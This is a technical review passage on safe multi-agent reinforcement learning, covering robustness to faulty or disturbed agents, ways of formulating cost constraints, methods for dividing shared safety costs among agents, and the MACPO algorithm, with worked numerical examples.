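The paper's solution is to estimate the effect of the replacement separately from the effect of the remaining agent's response. This assumes that the replacement doesn't depend on the agents' current actions, which is reasonable for a scheduled swap or a random breakdown but wrong when a robot disables its partner by driving into it. In that case, the robot's own action causes the lost return, and removing that loss from the learning signal would also remove a reason to avoid the collision.

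Faults during training can help the other agents learn to cope with them. Mguni and colleagues added their deliberate malfunctions to training with QMIX, an algorithm that learns the values of actions and derives policies from them. When agents malfunctioned in tests, these teams received between 9.3% and 114.9% more reward than teams trained with QMIX alone. They also collided in a smaller share of the road-network episodes.

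Such training isn't always necessary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) simulated drones that collect data from sensors on the ground. One policy was trained with teams of one to eight drones, none of which failed during a mission. It completed 99.6% of missions when no drones failed and 99.7% when each drone had a 0.2% chance of permanently dropping out at every step. Adding such failures to training didn't consistently improve results. But a policy trained only with teams of five succeeded much less often as failures became more frequent. It apparently lacked experience with smaller teams rather than with failures themselves, although the study trained each policy only once.

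These faults were mild because a failed drone vanished from the simulation and the other drones received this information immediately. A robot that breaks down in a narrow aisle, by contrast, remains there as an obstacle.

### Disturbing some of six agents

Zhu and colleagues measured how much disturbing a few agents can raise the cost in a team trained with safety constraints. In their main experiment, six agents jointly control two simulated robot hands that must turn two objects around each other. The cost is the number of steps on which one particular finger moves beyond its permitted range. After training, with the policies fixed, the researchers altered the observations of one, two or three randomly chosen agents by at most 0.06 per value, in a way intended to raise the cost.

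They tested four algorithms. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are the two constrained methods from Gu and colleagues' 2021 experiments. HASAC-Lag also penalizes expected cost, while WCMASAC penalizes the average cost of the worst outcomes. Each table cell gives the reward per episode, then the cost.

| Algorithm | Undisturbed | 1 agent disturbed | 2 agents disturbed | 3 agents disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
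| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 618.7 / 0 | 619.3 / 8.3 | 634.7 / 10.7 | 626.6 / 21.4 |
| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 530.2 / 106.5 | 544.8 / 126.4 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 640.0 / 13.2 | 635.7 / 18.8 | 634.9 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 544.0 / 35.3 | 548.0 / 43.1 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

Cost rose with every additional agent under all four algorithms, but average reward never fell below its undisturbed level, so monitoring reward alone would not have revealed the problem. The small gains in reward mean little because the reported spread was between 31 and 74 points.

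Random noise of the same size affected the algorithms differently. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed at 0 even with three agents affected, so a test using only random noise would have missed its weakness. MACPO's cost rose to 95.8, 107.2 and 128.8, almost as high as with the targeted disturbance, and its reward fell slightly, to 497.4 with three agents affected. MACPO seems sensitive to inaccurate observations in general, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was vulnerable only to particular ones.

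The experiment shows less about how harm spreads between agents. The cost concerns a single finger, and the totals don't show how much of it arose because the disturbance hit the agent controlling that finger. Overextending a finger is also a fairly mild violation. But in a second task, where six agents control a running robot that must keep away from moving obstacles, cost again rose with the number of disturbed agents under all four algorithms.

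### Why the upper bound does not predict the growth

Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the cost such a disturbance can add. Suppose that for one step it changes the observations of m agents by at most ε each. The proof first bounds the change in the agents' behaviour. If L is the sensitivity of the most sensitive policy, one agent's action probabilities shift by at most L·ε, and those of all m agents together by at most m·L·ε.

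The proof then limits how much those changes can matter. If B is the most that one agent's action can change the expected future cost, changing m agents' actions one after another can change it by at most m·B. Combining the two gives

increase in expected cost ≤ 2 · (m·L·ε) · (m·B) = 2·m²·ε·L·B

The bound therefore grows with the square of the number of affected agents, m, and linearly with the size of the disturbance, ε. If the disturbance continues for the whole episode, the bound has another term that grows with m³ and ε², because the agents also reach states they would not normally visit.

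The measured costs grew much more slowly than the square of the number of agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost went from 8.3 to 10.7 and then 21.4, while quadratic growth would have taken it to 33.2 and 74.7. MACPO's cost rose by 40.4 with one agent disturbed, 60.3 with two and 63.7 with three, so the third agent added very little. Larger disturbances didn't always raise the cost. With two or three WCMASAC agents affected, the attack was strongest at a disturbance of about 0.06 rather than at the largest size tested.

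All of this is consistent with the bound, which is only an upper limit on the increase. Because the bound must hold in every case, it assumes that every agent is as sensitive as the most sensitive one, that each has the greatest possible influence on the cost, and that all the changes push in the harmful direction. It also doesn't account for teammates compensating. The same method gives an equally large limit on how far the cost could fall.

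A bound like this can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100. If L = 1, B = 100 and ε = 0.06, the one-step bound is 12 for one affected agent, 48 for two and 108 for three, which is already more than the maximum possible cost. If the disturbance lasts the whole episode, the bound exceeds 15,000 even with one affected agent. The formula suggests that the number of affected agents may matter more than the size of the disturbance, and the experimental results are broadly consistent with this, but a designer can't use the formula to estimate how much cost to expect.

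### Lost performance and hidden violations

A fault's effect on performance is separate from its effect on safety. If two robots collide and block the only aisle, deliveries stop and the reward drops, so the problem is obvious. A collision that only scratches a load may leave the reward unchanged. A team can also lose performance without any violation, as when training penalizes all the robots equally for a collision and they learn to stand still.

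This distinction helps explain two apparently conflicting effects of team size. Mguni and colleagues observe that one malfunction disrupts a small team disproportionately, because few others can take over the work. Consistent with this, training with malfunctions raised returns by 114.9% in StarCraft battles with three soldiers per side but by only 9.3% with eight. But a large team also contains more pairs that can collide. Adding robots to a warehouse may therefore make both deliveries more dependable and accidents more frequent.

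Teammates that might have compensated for one faulty agent can also fail to compensate for several. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) found a comparable decline in teams of language models with misaligned members. As the number of misaligned teammates rose, the accuracy of one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, fell from 35.1% to 29.1% and then to 24.3%.

Team reward can be a poor indicator of whether disturbing one agent has lasting effects on others. Shefin and colleagues disturbed the same agent in the same way at two moments, one when its action strongly influenced a teammate and one when it had little influence. In 54.5% to 82.4% of these pairs, depending on the task and algorithm, the teammate's policy stayed unstable for longer after the disturbance at the influential moment. Team reward fell more after that disturbance in only 47.7% to 62.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.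 The tasks did not include a measure of safety, so the instability was not necessarily dangerous.

Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the critic's predicted cost with the actual cost, and watching for episodes in which cost rises while reward stays normal. This would have exposed the violations in their own experiment, but it requires continuing to measure cost after training ends. It also can't detect a fault that teammates fully compensate for, because the cost doesn't change. Finding such a fault requires records of each agent's behaviour, such as the speed of the robot that repeatedly has to slow down.

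## Stating the safety requirement as costs and limits

The designer of a safe team must first decide what training should enforce, because even a perfect training method enforces only the requirement it is given. The designer must choose which events incur a cost, which agents the cost is assigned to, and whether the limit applies on average or at every step.

### Four kinds of requirement

In these formulas, c_t is the cost at step t, E is an average over episodes and P is a probability.

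| Requirement | Formula | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ c₀ + γ·c₁ + γ²·c₂ + … ] ≤ d | Harm that adds up and is tolerable in small amounts, such as wear or energy use |
| Probability of violation | P( any unsafe state during the episode ) ≤ δ | An accident that ruins the whole mission, such as a collision |
| Peak cost | E[ largest c_t in the episode ] ≤ w | Harm that depends on the worst moment, such as the tilt of a fragile load |
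| Every state | c_t ≤ w at every step, with probability 1 | A rule with no exceptions, such as a speed limit near people |

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven such formulations. It attributes the popularity of the first partly to the fact that a cost that adds up like a reward fits the existing mathematics of value functions. The peak-cost formula comes from *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

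One system may need more than one kind of limit. *DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone delivery service. The drones must obey strict speed and altitude limits at every moment over dense urban areas and hospital helipads, but their energy use has to stay within bounds only on average. The paper calls the every-step limit a "peak constraint", although it is stricter than a limit on the average of peaks.

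The requirements are related but not interchangeable. If every step in an unsafe state costs 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on that number therefore keeps the probability at or below 1%. But this limit may be far stricter than necessary. If 1% of episodes contain a violation and each of those episodes has 50 unsafe steps, the probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the limit.

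Discounting breaks the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts for just under 0.05, so a team that collides at that step in every episode still meets a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a per-step limit implies a limit on the total. If the cost is at most 0.1 on each of 100 steps, the discounted total is at most 6.3. But a team can keep its total below 6.3 and still violate the per-step limit. For example, a cost of 1 on each of the first six steps and 0 afterwards gives a discounted total of 5.9, although the cost on each of those six steps is ten times the limit.

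Stricter requirements usually reduce reward and narrow the choice of software. According to Wachi and colleagues, the widely used code libraries mostly support limits on either the expected total cost or each episode's total cost.

### What an average hides

Two teams each run 100 episodes, with the force of each contact as the cost. Team A has one crash with a cost of 100 and touches nothing in the other 99 episodes. Team B has one light scrape with a cost of 1 in every episode. Both teams meet a limit of 1 on the expected total cost per episode.

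| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost | 1 | 1 |
| Average peak cost | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with any contact | 1% | 100% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Highest cost at any step | 100 | 1 |

Peak cost doesn't distinguish the teams because it averages each episode's maximum cost over all episodes. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee has the same weakness because it holds only in expectation.

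A limit on the probability of contact does distinguish the two teams, but it favours team A. That is the wrong choice if a cost of 1 means a scratched bumper and a cost of 100 means an injured worker. The builder could instead define the unsafe event as a contact with a cost above 10, which happens in 1% of team A's episodes and none of team B's.

Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. Kushwaha and colleagues suggest it for rare but severe outcomes, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. If the average cost in the worst 5% of cases were limited to 1, team B would meet the limit and team A would not.

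The builder can also require the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, not just on average. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step, with a limit that shrinks as the team's total cost grows. Ignoring discounting, a robot that has accumulated a cost of 2 under a limit of 3 may add at most 1 on its next step.

### Individual and shared costs

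An individual cost C(s, aⁱ), as in Gu and colleagues' constrained Markov game, suits a robot's own speed, battery use or contact with a wall, because the agent that incurs the cost can usually reduce it.

Giving each agent its own cost limit works less well when one agent endangers another. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains cars to merge onto a motorway among human drivers, with a separate cost limit for each car. The cost includes collisions and a term that grows as the time to a collision with the vehicle in front or behind shrinks. A car that is being tailgated therefore incurs a cost that the tailgater causes.

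A shared cost C(s, a¹, …, aⁿ), such as a collision of a jointly carried load, has one limit for the whole team. A shared limit can also link agents whose actions don't affect one another's states, as in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), where the agents' combined use of a resource must stay below a cap.

Dividing a shared cap into individual limits reduces flexibility. If three buildings share 30 kilowatts and each may use 10, one building can't use 14 even when the other two need only 5 each.

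Many systems need both shared and individual cost limits. Zheng and colleagues' method, SafeDiSTL, allows a robot to have its own cost limits alongside the shared one, each with its own multiplier. A robot that hits an obstacle is then still accountable for it, even if a teammate caused the load's collision.

### Charging everyone equally

The simplest way to train with a shared cost is to subtract the same penalty from every agent's reward. If the team has one common reward, errors in assigning blame to individual agents average out over enough episodes. Until then, they can bring the team to a standstill, as in Zheng and colleagues' payload example.

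More data doesn't solve the problem if the agents have separate rewards. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package and the other going to collect a package. Either could give way, but equal penalties leave both waiting.

Suppose that, collisions aside, entering at once is worth 5 more than waiting for the loaded robot and 1 more for the empty one. Each currently enters 20% of the time, and each loses 30 if they collide. The expected loss from entering is therefore 6, which makes entering worth −1 for the loaded robot and −5 for the empty one, relative to waiting. The next update makes both more likely to wait.

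If the empty robot bears three quarters of the total penalty of 60, it loses 45 per collision and the loaded robot loses 15. Entering is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the loaded robot and 1 − 9 = −8 to the empty one, so the loaded robot learns to go first.

With equal penalties, the standoff could eventually end on its own. Once the empty robot enters less than one time in six, the loaded robot would again benefit from entering, but by then it may enter too rarely to learn this.

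Giving each agent its own multiplier doesn't help if all the multipliers respond to the same team cost. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, such multipliers started equal and stayed equal throughout training.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a shared cost

SafeDiSTL assigns each agent a cost according to how strongly its action affected the violation. The designer first writes the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For the shared load, the requirement might be "always keep at least 5 cm between the load and every obstacle".

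STL provides a margin of satisfaction, called robustness, as well as a yes or no. For an "always" requirement, the margin is the worst value over the whole episode:

margin = smallest value of (gap − 5 cm) over all steps and obstacles

A margin of 2 means the load never came closer than 7 cm, and a margin of −4 means it came as close as 1 cm. If the margin is negative, the episode's cost is the margin's absolute value, which is 4 in the second case. Otherwise, the cost is 0.

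The training also needs to know when the cost arose. Following Zhao and colleagues, SafeDiSTL records the worst violation so far and adds a cost only when that record grows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (cm) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Violation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst violation so far | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Added cost | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The added costs sum to 4, the episode's worst violation. This expresses the peak as a sum, which policy optimization can handle. SafeDiSTL doesn't discount the sum, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. However, steps 4 and 5 add no cost even though the load is still too close. If the duration of a violation matters, the designer should add a cost for every step it lasts, which would give a total of 12 here.

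SafeDiSTL next divides the added cost of 3 at step 3 among the agents. For each agent, it calculates how much the episode's margin would change if that agent's action at that step changed slightly while the other recorded actions stayed the same. It computes this derivative by tracing the action's effect through the simulated physics to the end of the episode, so the result includes delayed effects. Because the exact margin depends only on the worst moment, the derivative uses a smoothed version that near-misses also affect. The costs still come from the exact margin.

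The size of the derivative is the agent's sensitivity, z. With N agents and an added cost Δc, agent i receives

cᵢ = N · Δc · zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

If three agents have sensitivities of 4, 1 and 1 and the team's cost is 3, the first agent is responsible for 4/6 of that cost, which is 2, and the others for 0.5 each. Multiplying these shares by N = 3 gives 6, 1.5 and 1.5, which again average 3. If the agents were assigned equal costs instead, each would get 3.

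Each agent's policy update then combines the team's reward advantage with the advantage for that agent's share of the cost. The multiplier, which sets the weight on cost, depends only on the total team cost, so dividing the cost among agents does not change whether the team is within its limit.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the cost this way does not keep the policy gradient unbiased, even though the total is unchanged. SafeDiSTL therefore gives each agent a clearer signal, but its gradient is less correct on average. It also uses only the size of each agent's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pulls the load away from an obstacle is assigned the same share of the cost as one that pushes equally hard towards it.

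### What the experiments support

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with reward-only MAPPO and two constrained methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, on three simulated tasks with six training runs per method:

- In transport, three agents push a package past one, two or three obstacles without letting it touch them.
- In navigation, four agents pass through two barriers of obstacles while staying close enough together to keep their communication network connected.
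- In traffic control, six districts regulate how many vehicles they send into a shared centre, which must not become overloaded.

The first four rows of the table give the percentage of test episodes in which the team reached its goal without a violation. The last row gives the number of completed trips as a percentage of MAPPO's. The equal-charging column comes from a separate experiment that replaced the sensitivity-based shares with equal ones. It shows the best of four variants, except in the traffic row, where it shows the best of those that kept overloads rare.

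| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal charging | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 | 43.9 |
| Traffic (trips) | 100 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 78.6 | 71.4 |

In transport, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two constrained methods. The ratio was smallest on the course with three obstacles, where the difference between 3.5% and 2.2% is within the variation between training runs. In navigation, SafeDiSTL increased the rate of safe success by about a third, from 32.8% to 43.9%; the reported improvement of 11.1% is in percentage points. The gain came from reaching the goal more often, since SafeDiSTL kept the network connected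 in slightly fewer episodes than MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7% against 56.6%). In traffic, SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three methods almost eliminated overloads.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the cost. The two constrained baselines counted violations at every step instead of using the running maximum. In transport and navigation, they also trained a separate network for each agent, while SafeDiSTL used one network for all.

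The experiment that assigns cost equally to all agents is a better test, and it supports SafeDiSTL's way of dividing the cost in transport and navigation. With one obstacle and the running-maximum cost, teams whose agents were assigned equal costs kept the package clear of the obstacle in about 75% of episodes but reached the goal in at most 8.4%, as the deadlock explanation predicts.

In traffic, however, equal charging completed more trips than SafeDiSTL and overloaded the centre for only 0.5% as long as MAPPO did, compared with 0.3% for SafeDiSTL. SafeDiSTL's advantage over the baselines there therefore can't come from how it divides the cost. Perhaps the districts affect the centre so similarly that there is little to gain from telling them apart. The traffic result was also fragile, since the equally charged team overloaded the centre as much as MAPPO did when the researchers changed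 only the rule for adjusting the multiplier.

### Assigning responsibility without derivatives

SafeDiSTL needs complete episodes and a simulator whose physics it can differentiate. The derivatives can be hard to obtain when objects make and break contact, as they do in most handling tasks. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. In their transport task, three agents each choose two numbers at each of 500 steps, so one full-length episode could require 3,000 reruns.

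Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), a method by Cao and colleagues, avoids this by learning the shares during training. It copies the current training state several times, continues each copy for a few updates with the current shares, and measures the agents' total reward. From these results it estimates how the shares should change, then discards the copies and continues the real training with the new shares. The multiplier still depends only on the team cost. LiRA assigns the burden to the agents that can bear it with the least loss of reward, which need not be the agents that caused the violation, just as the empty robot in the corridor is no more to blame than the loaded one.

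Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four tasks with 3 to 400 agents, and it had the highest average total reward in all four. In a driving task, LiRA had 0.89 safety events per thousand steps, which is under the limit of 1, while dividing the penalty equally led to 1.02. In a task where three buildings share a limit on electricity, LiRA put more of the penalty on the two that were cooling too much. In the episode the researchers examined, those two buildings used less electricity and became more comfortable.

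The electricity results also show that an average can meet a limit while individual runs violate it. LiRA's mean excess demand was 28.73 kilowatt-hours, just within the limit of 28.76. But the standard deviation over the three training runs was 7.48, which is possible only if at least one run exceeded the limit by more than 4 kilowatt-hours. The same reasoning shows that at least one run with equal shares exceeded it too. LiRA was also sensitive to its settings, and its total reward fell below that of equal shares when it looked ahead three or four updates instead of two.

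CARGO compares each car with a safe reference policy. A generative model predicts several ways the surrounding traffic could respond to the car's action, and CARGO estimates the risk in the worst of them. If that risk is 0.30 for the chosen action and 0.10 under the reference policy, the car is responsible for the excess of 0.20. A car that takes less risk than the reference has no responsibility, even if another car hits it. The result depends on the traffic model and the reference policy. If the reference policy were reckless, a reckless driver would have little or no excess risk. In dense simulated traffic, CARGO's crash rate was 56% lower than that of the best baseline, but this figure reflects the whole method, not only how it assigns responsibility.

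*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more principled approach from game theory, the Shapley value. The calculation adds the agents' actual behaviour one at a time and measures how much each addition raises the probability of the bad outcome, then averages each agent's effect over every possible order. It assumes that agents not yet added act to make that outcome as unlikely as possible.

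The Shapley value can assign responsibility even when no agent could have prevented the harm by acting differently on its own. Suppose two robots carry a load that falls if either lets go, and both let go. A comparison that changes one robot's action at a time finds neither responsible, because the load would still have fallen. Under the Shapley value, whichever robot comes first in the order raises the probability of a fall from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each is responsible for half. The calculation grows quickly with team size, and ten agents already form 1,024 possible groups.

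### Setting a limit that the team can meet

A limit should be based on how much harm is acceptable in operation. If a warehouse runs 200 episodes a day and one collision a year is acceptable, that is one collision in 73,000 episodes, so the probability of a collision must not exceed about 0.0014% per episode. A limit of 1%, which might look strict during training, would allow two collisions a day.

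The limit used in training should be tighter than the real one, because the algorithm has only estimates of the cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) derives a margin for a single agent that covers both random sampling error and systematic bias in the estimates. If the real limit is 0.05 and the margin is 0.02, the builder trains to a limit of 0.03.

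The theoretical margin requires many episodes per update. For a cost requirement with values between −1 and 1, the formula from Mestres and colleagues gives about 22,000 episodes to keep the sampling error alone within 0.02 with 95% confidence, and the gradient estimates need more. They trained policies for a real humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not satisfy all the assumptions behind the guarantee.

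The builder still has to test the finished policy on new episodes to check that it meets the real limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) accepts a policy only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its probability of violation is within the limit, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED". A run of 100 episodes without a violation is not enough to support a limit of 1%, because a policy that violates the requirement in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of producing such a run. It takes 299 episodes without a violation to bring that chance below 5%.

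A joint policy that meets every agent's limit may not exist, even if each agent could meet its own limit alone. Suppose two robots reach a narrow aisle together in every episode, one must wait 10 seconds for the other, and each robot's cost is its waiting time. They cannot both meet an average limit of 4 seconds, because their waiting times add up to at least 10. They can both meet an average limit of 5 if they take turns waiting. But they cannot both meet a limit of 5 in every episode, because one of them always has to wait 10 seconds.

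CARGO includes a check of this kind during training. It estimates how much each car can reduce its risk in one update, scales the reductions it requires to match, and then verifies that the cars can meet these requirements and all the cost limits together.

When a requirement applies at every step, whether it can be met also depends on the starting state. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) points out that some states satisfy the requirement but lead inevitably to a violation. Suppose two robots approach each other at 2 metres per second each, and each can brake at 2 metres per second squared. Each needs 1 metre to stop. If they are 1.5 metres apart, they have not collided yet, but no joint policy can prevent a collision. At 2.5 metres they can still stop in time, but only if both brake. If episodes can start with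 the robots moving at this speed and only 1.5 metres apart, no amount of training can satisfy the requirement.

When training fails to meet a limit, it can be hard to tell whether the limit is unachievable or the algorithm missed a policy that meets it. In Cao and colleagues' inventory task with 400 agents, none of the three methods met one of the two limits on rejected orders. Training a team only to minimize violations, ignoring reward, can help settle the question. Li and Azizan train one of each agent's two policies this way. If the team meets every limit at once, the limits are achievable. If it doesn't, they may still be achievable, because the training could have missed a better policy. But if robots sharing an aisle have a 1% limit on collision probability, and repeated attempts never get below 3%, widening the aisle or slowing the robots is likely to help more than another training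 algorithm.

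## Limiting the cost of each policy update

Once the designer has set the costs and limits, training must keep the policies within those limits as they change. One approach is to predict the cost after each update and allow only updates that keep the predicted cost within its limit. For a single agent, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by adding cost limits to the trust region of TRPO. Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends CPO to teams whose agents update one after another, as in HATRPO.

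MACPO has an idealized version, which comes with a theorem, and a practical version for neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

### How far an update can raise a cost

For reward, MACPO splits the joint advantage into one term per agent, as HATRPO does. Each term is the change in expected reward from fixing one more agent's action, so the terms add up to the joint advantage.

For costs, Gu and colleagues state an upper bound. If J_C is the expected cost of agent i, then

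J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + L_C(π′ⁱ) + K · (KL¹ + KL² + … + KLⁿ)

L_C is the estimated change in cost from agent i's own new policy, based on the old records. Each KL term is the largest KL divergence, over all states, between one agent's old and new policies. The last part of the bound is a margin for error, like the penalty in the TRPO bound. The coefficient K is the agent's largest cost advantage multiplied by 4γ/(1 − γ)².

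This margin is very conservative. Suppose a robot has 0.10 of cost to spare, its largest cost advantage is 0.35, and γ is 0.99. K is then 13,860, so the agents' KL terms can add up to at most about 0.000007, even if the predicted change in cost is zero. If one robot used all of this, it could raise the probability of an action from 50% to only about 50.2%.

### One round of updates

In the idealized version, each round has five steps:

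1. The training program computes the reward and cost advantages of the current joint policy.
2. It draws a random order for the agents.
3. It calculates how far the first agent's policy can change before the bound on some other agent's cost would exceed that agent's limit. This distance is the radius of the first agent's trust region.
4. Within this region, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward, minus a penalty for KL divergence, among those that keep the agent's own cost bound within its limit.
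5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next agent, after setting aside part of that agent's limit as an allowance for the changes already made.

For example, suppose K is only 50, and robot 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 and a limit of 0.30. Robot 1 updates first, with a KL divergence of 0.001, so the program sets aside 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 of robot 2's limit. Robot 2 must then choose a policy whose predicted rise in cost, plus 50 times its own KL divergence, is at most 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.05. If no change qualifies, it keeps its old policy, which is always an option if the joint policy was feasible at the start of the round.

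### The theorem and its assumptions

According to Gu and colleagues' theorem, the expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and every cost stays within its limit in every round. The theorem concerns expected discounted costs, so individual episodes can still exceed a limit. It also makes several assumptions:

- The first joint policy is feasible.
- The program knows every advantage exactly, in every state.
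- Each agent observes the full state, can choose any action probabilities in each state, and finds the best allowed policy exactly.
- All agents share one reward, and each agent's cost depends on the state and its own action.

The first assumption, that the starting policy is safe, is easy to miss because the published pseudocode permits an unsafe one. If an agent's cost is already above its limit, the formula for the trust region can give a negative radius, which no policy can satisfy. Kushwaha and colleagues also start from a feasible policy when they restate the proof.

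The cost half of the proof has a more serious problem. For a team, the TRPO argument requires the cost advantage of the joint action. Gu and colleagues instead use the cost advantage of the agent's own action, averaged over the other agents' actions under their old policies. This leaves out the direct effect of the other agents' new behaviour on the agent's cost.

The bound fails in a simple case where robot 1 can't move and incurs a cost of 1 if robot 2 hits it. Nothing robot 1 does affects this cost, so all its cost advantages are 0, and so are L_C and K. The bound therefore implies that robot 1's expected cost can't rise, however much robot 2's policy changes. But if robot 2 starts cutting the corner and hits robot 1 in 30% of episodes instead of 10%, robot 1's expected cost triples.

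The guarantee holds if other agents' actions don't affect an agent's expected cost, but that condition excludes much of what makes multi-agent safety difficult, including Gu and colleagues' own example of a car that runs a red light and endangers others later. The guarantee could be repaired by predicting how each agent's update affects every agent's cost. With ten agents and one cost each, this takes 100 predictions per round instead of 10. The reward half of the theorem doesn't have this problem, because its decomposition includes every agent's action.

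The problem would not show up with the benchmark robots in the 2021 experiments. The agents there control joints of the same robot, and the cost depends on where that robot is, so each agent's cost already reflects its own influence. In a warehouse, the designer can get a similar effect by assigning the cost of a collision to every robot that could have caused it, rather than only to the robot that was hit.

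### From the theorem to a usable algorithm

The practical version of MACPO takes larger steps and is simpler to compute. It caps each agent's average KL divergence over the recorded states at a fixed δ, instead of using the maximum over all states. It also removes the margin K from the cost limits, so they no longer account for earlier agents' changes.

For each agent in turn, it then looks for a change x in the network's parameters that solves

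maximize g·x, subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½·xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here g is the gradient of the predicted reward, b is the gradient of the predicted cost, and c is the current cost minus its limit, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The predicted reward and cost are linear approximations. The matrix H gives a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, so parameters that barely affect the agent's behaviour can change more than parameters that affect it strongly.

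For a network with 100,000 parameters, H has ten billion entries. MACPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient method, which finds the step through repeated multiplications without inverting H.

Because the approximations may be wrong, MACPO then performs a line search, testing the full step on the recorded data and shortening it until the predicted reward improves and the predicted cost is within its limit. If no step inside the trust region can meet the limit, MACPO takes a recovery step that lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of reward.

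### A constrained step in numbers

Suppose a policy has two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ is 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. The reward gradient is (4, 3) and the cost gradient is (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the cost.

| Situation | Step | Predicted reward | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit | (0.08, 0.06) | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| 0.06 of cost to spare | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.48 | +0.06 |
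| 0.15 over the limit | (−0.10, 0) | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 over the limit | (−0.05, 0.087) | +0.06 | −0.05 |

Without a cost limit, the best step follows the reward gradient and raises the cost by 0.08. If the cost can rise by only 0.06, the first parameter can rise by at most 0.06. MACPO uses the rest of the step length to change the second parameter and loses only 0.02 of the gain.

If the cost is 0.15 over its limit, even the best step lowers it by only 0.10, so MACPO takes the recovery step, which leaves the cost 0.05 over the limit. If the gradients stay the same, the next update can remove the remaining excess and still increase the reward slightly.

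The constrained step is also the best step for the objective "reward minus 1.75 times cost". MACPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update from the gradients and the remaining cost allowance, so no multiplier carries over between updates.

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), a single-agent method in the *GUARD* (2023) benchmark, first takes the best step for reward and then moves the policy to the nearest point that meets the cost limit. If the cost is 0.06 below the limit and distance is measured between parameters, the resulting step is (0.06, 0.06), with a gain of 0.42 compared with CPO's 0.48. If the cost is 0.15 over the limit, the step is (−0.15, 0.06). This removes the whole excess at once, but the step is longer than 0.1, so predictions of its effects are less reliable.

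### Two agents under one limit

Suppose two robots have the gradients from this example and share one collision limit, and their current cost is 0.06 below it. If each robot plans its update as though it could use the whole 0.06, the predicted cost rises by 0.12 and ends up 0.06 over the limit.

| Division of the 0.06 | Robot 1's step | Robot 2's step | Total cost | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
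| Each robot uses all of it | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.06, 0.08) | +0.12 | +0.96 |
| Robot 1 uses all of it | (0.06, 0.08) | (0, 0.10) | +0.06 | +0.78 |
| Each robot uses half | (0.03, 0.095) | (0.03, 0.095) | +0.06 | +0.81 |

Dividing the allowance equally works slightly better here than letting the first robot use all of it, but an unequal division could be better with different gradients.

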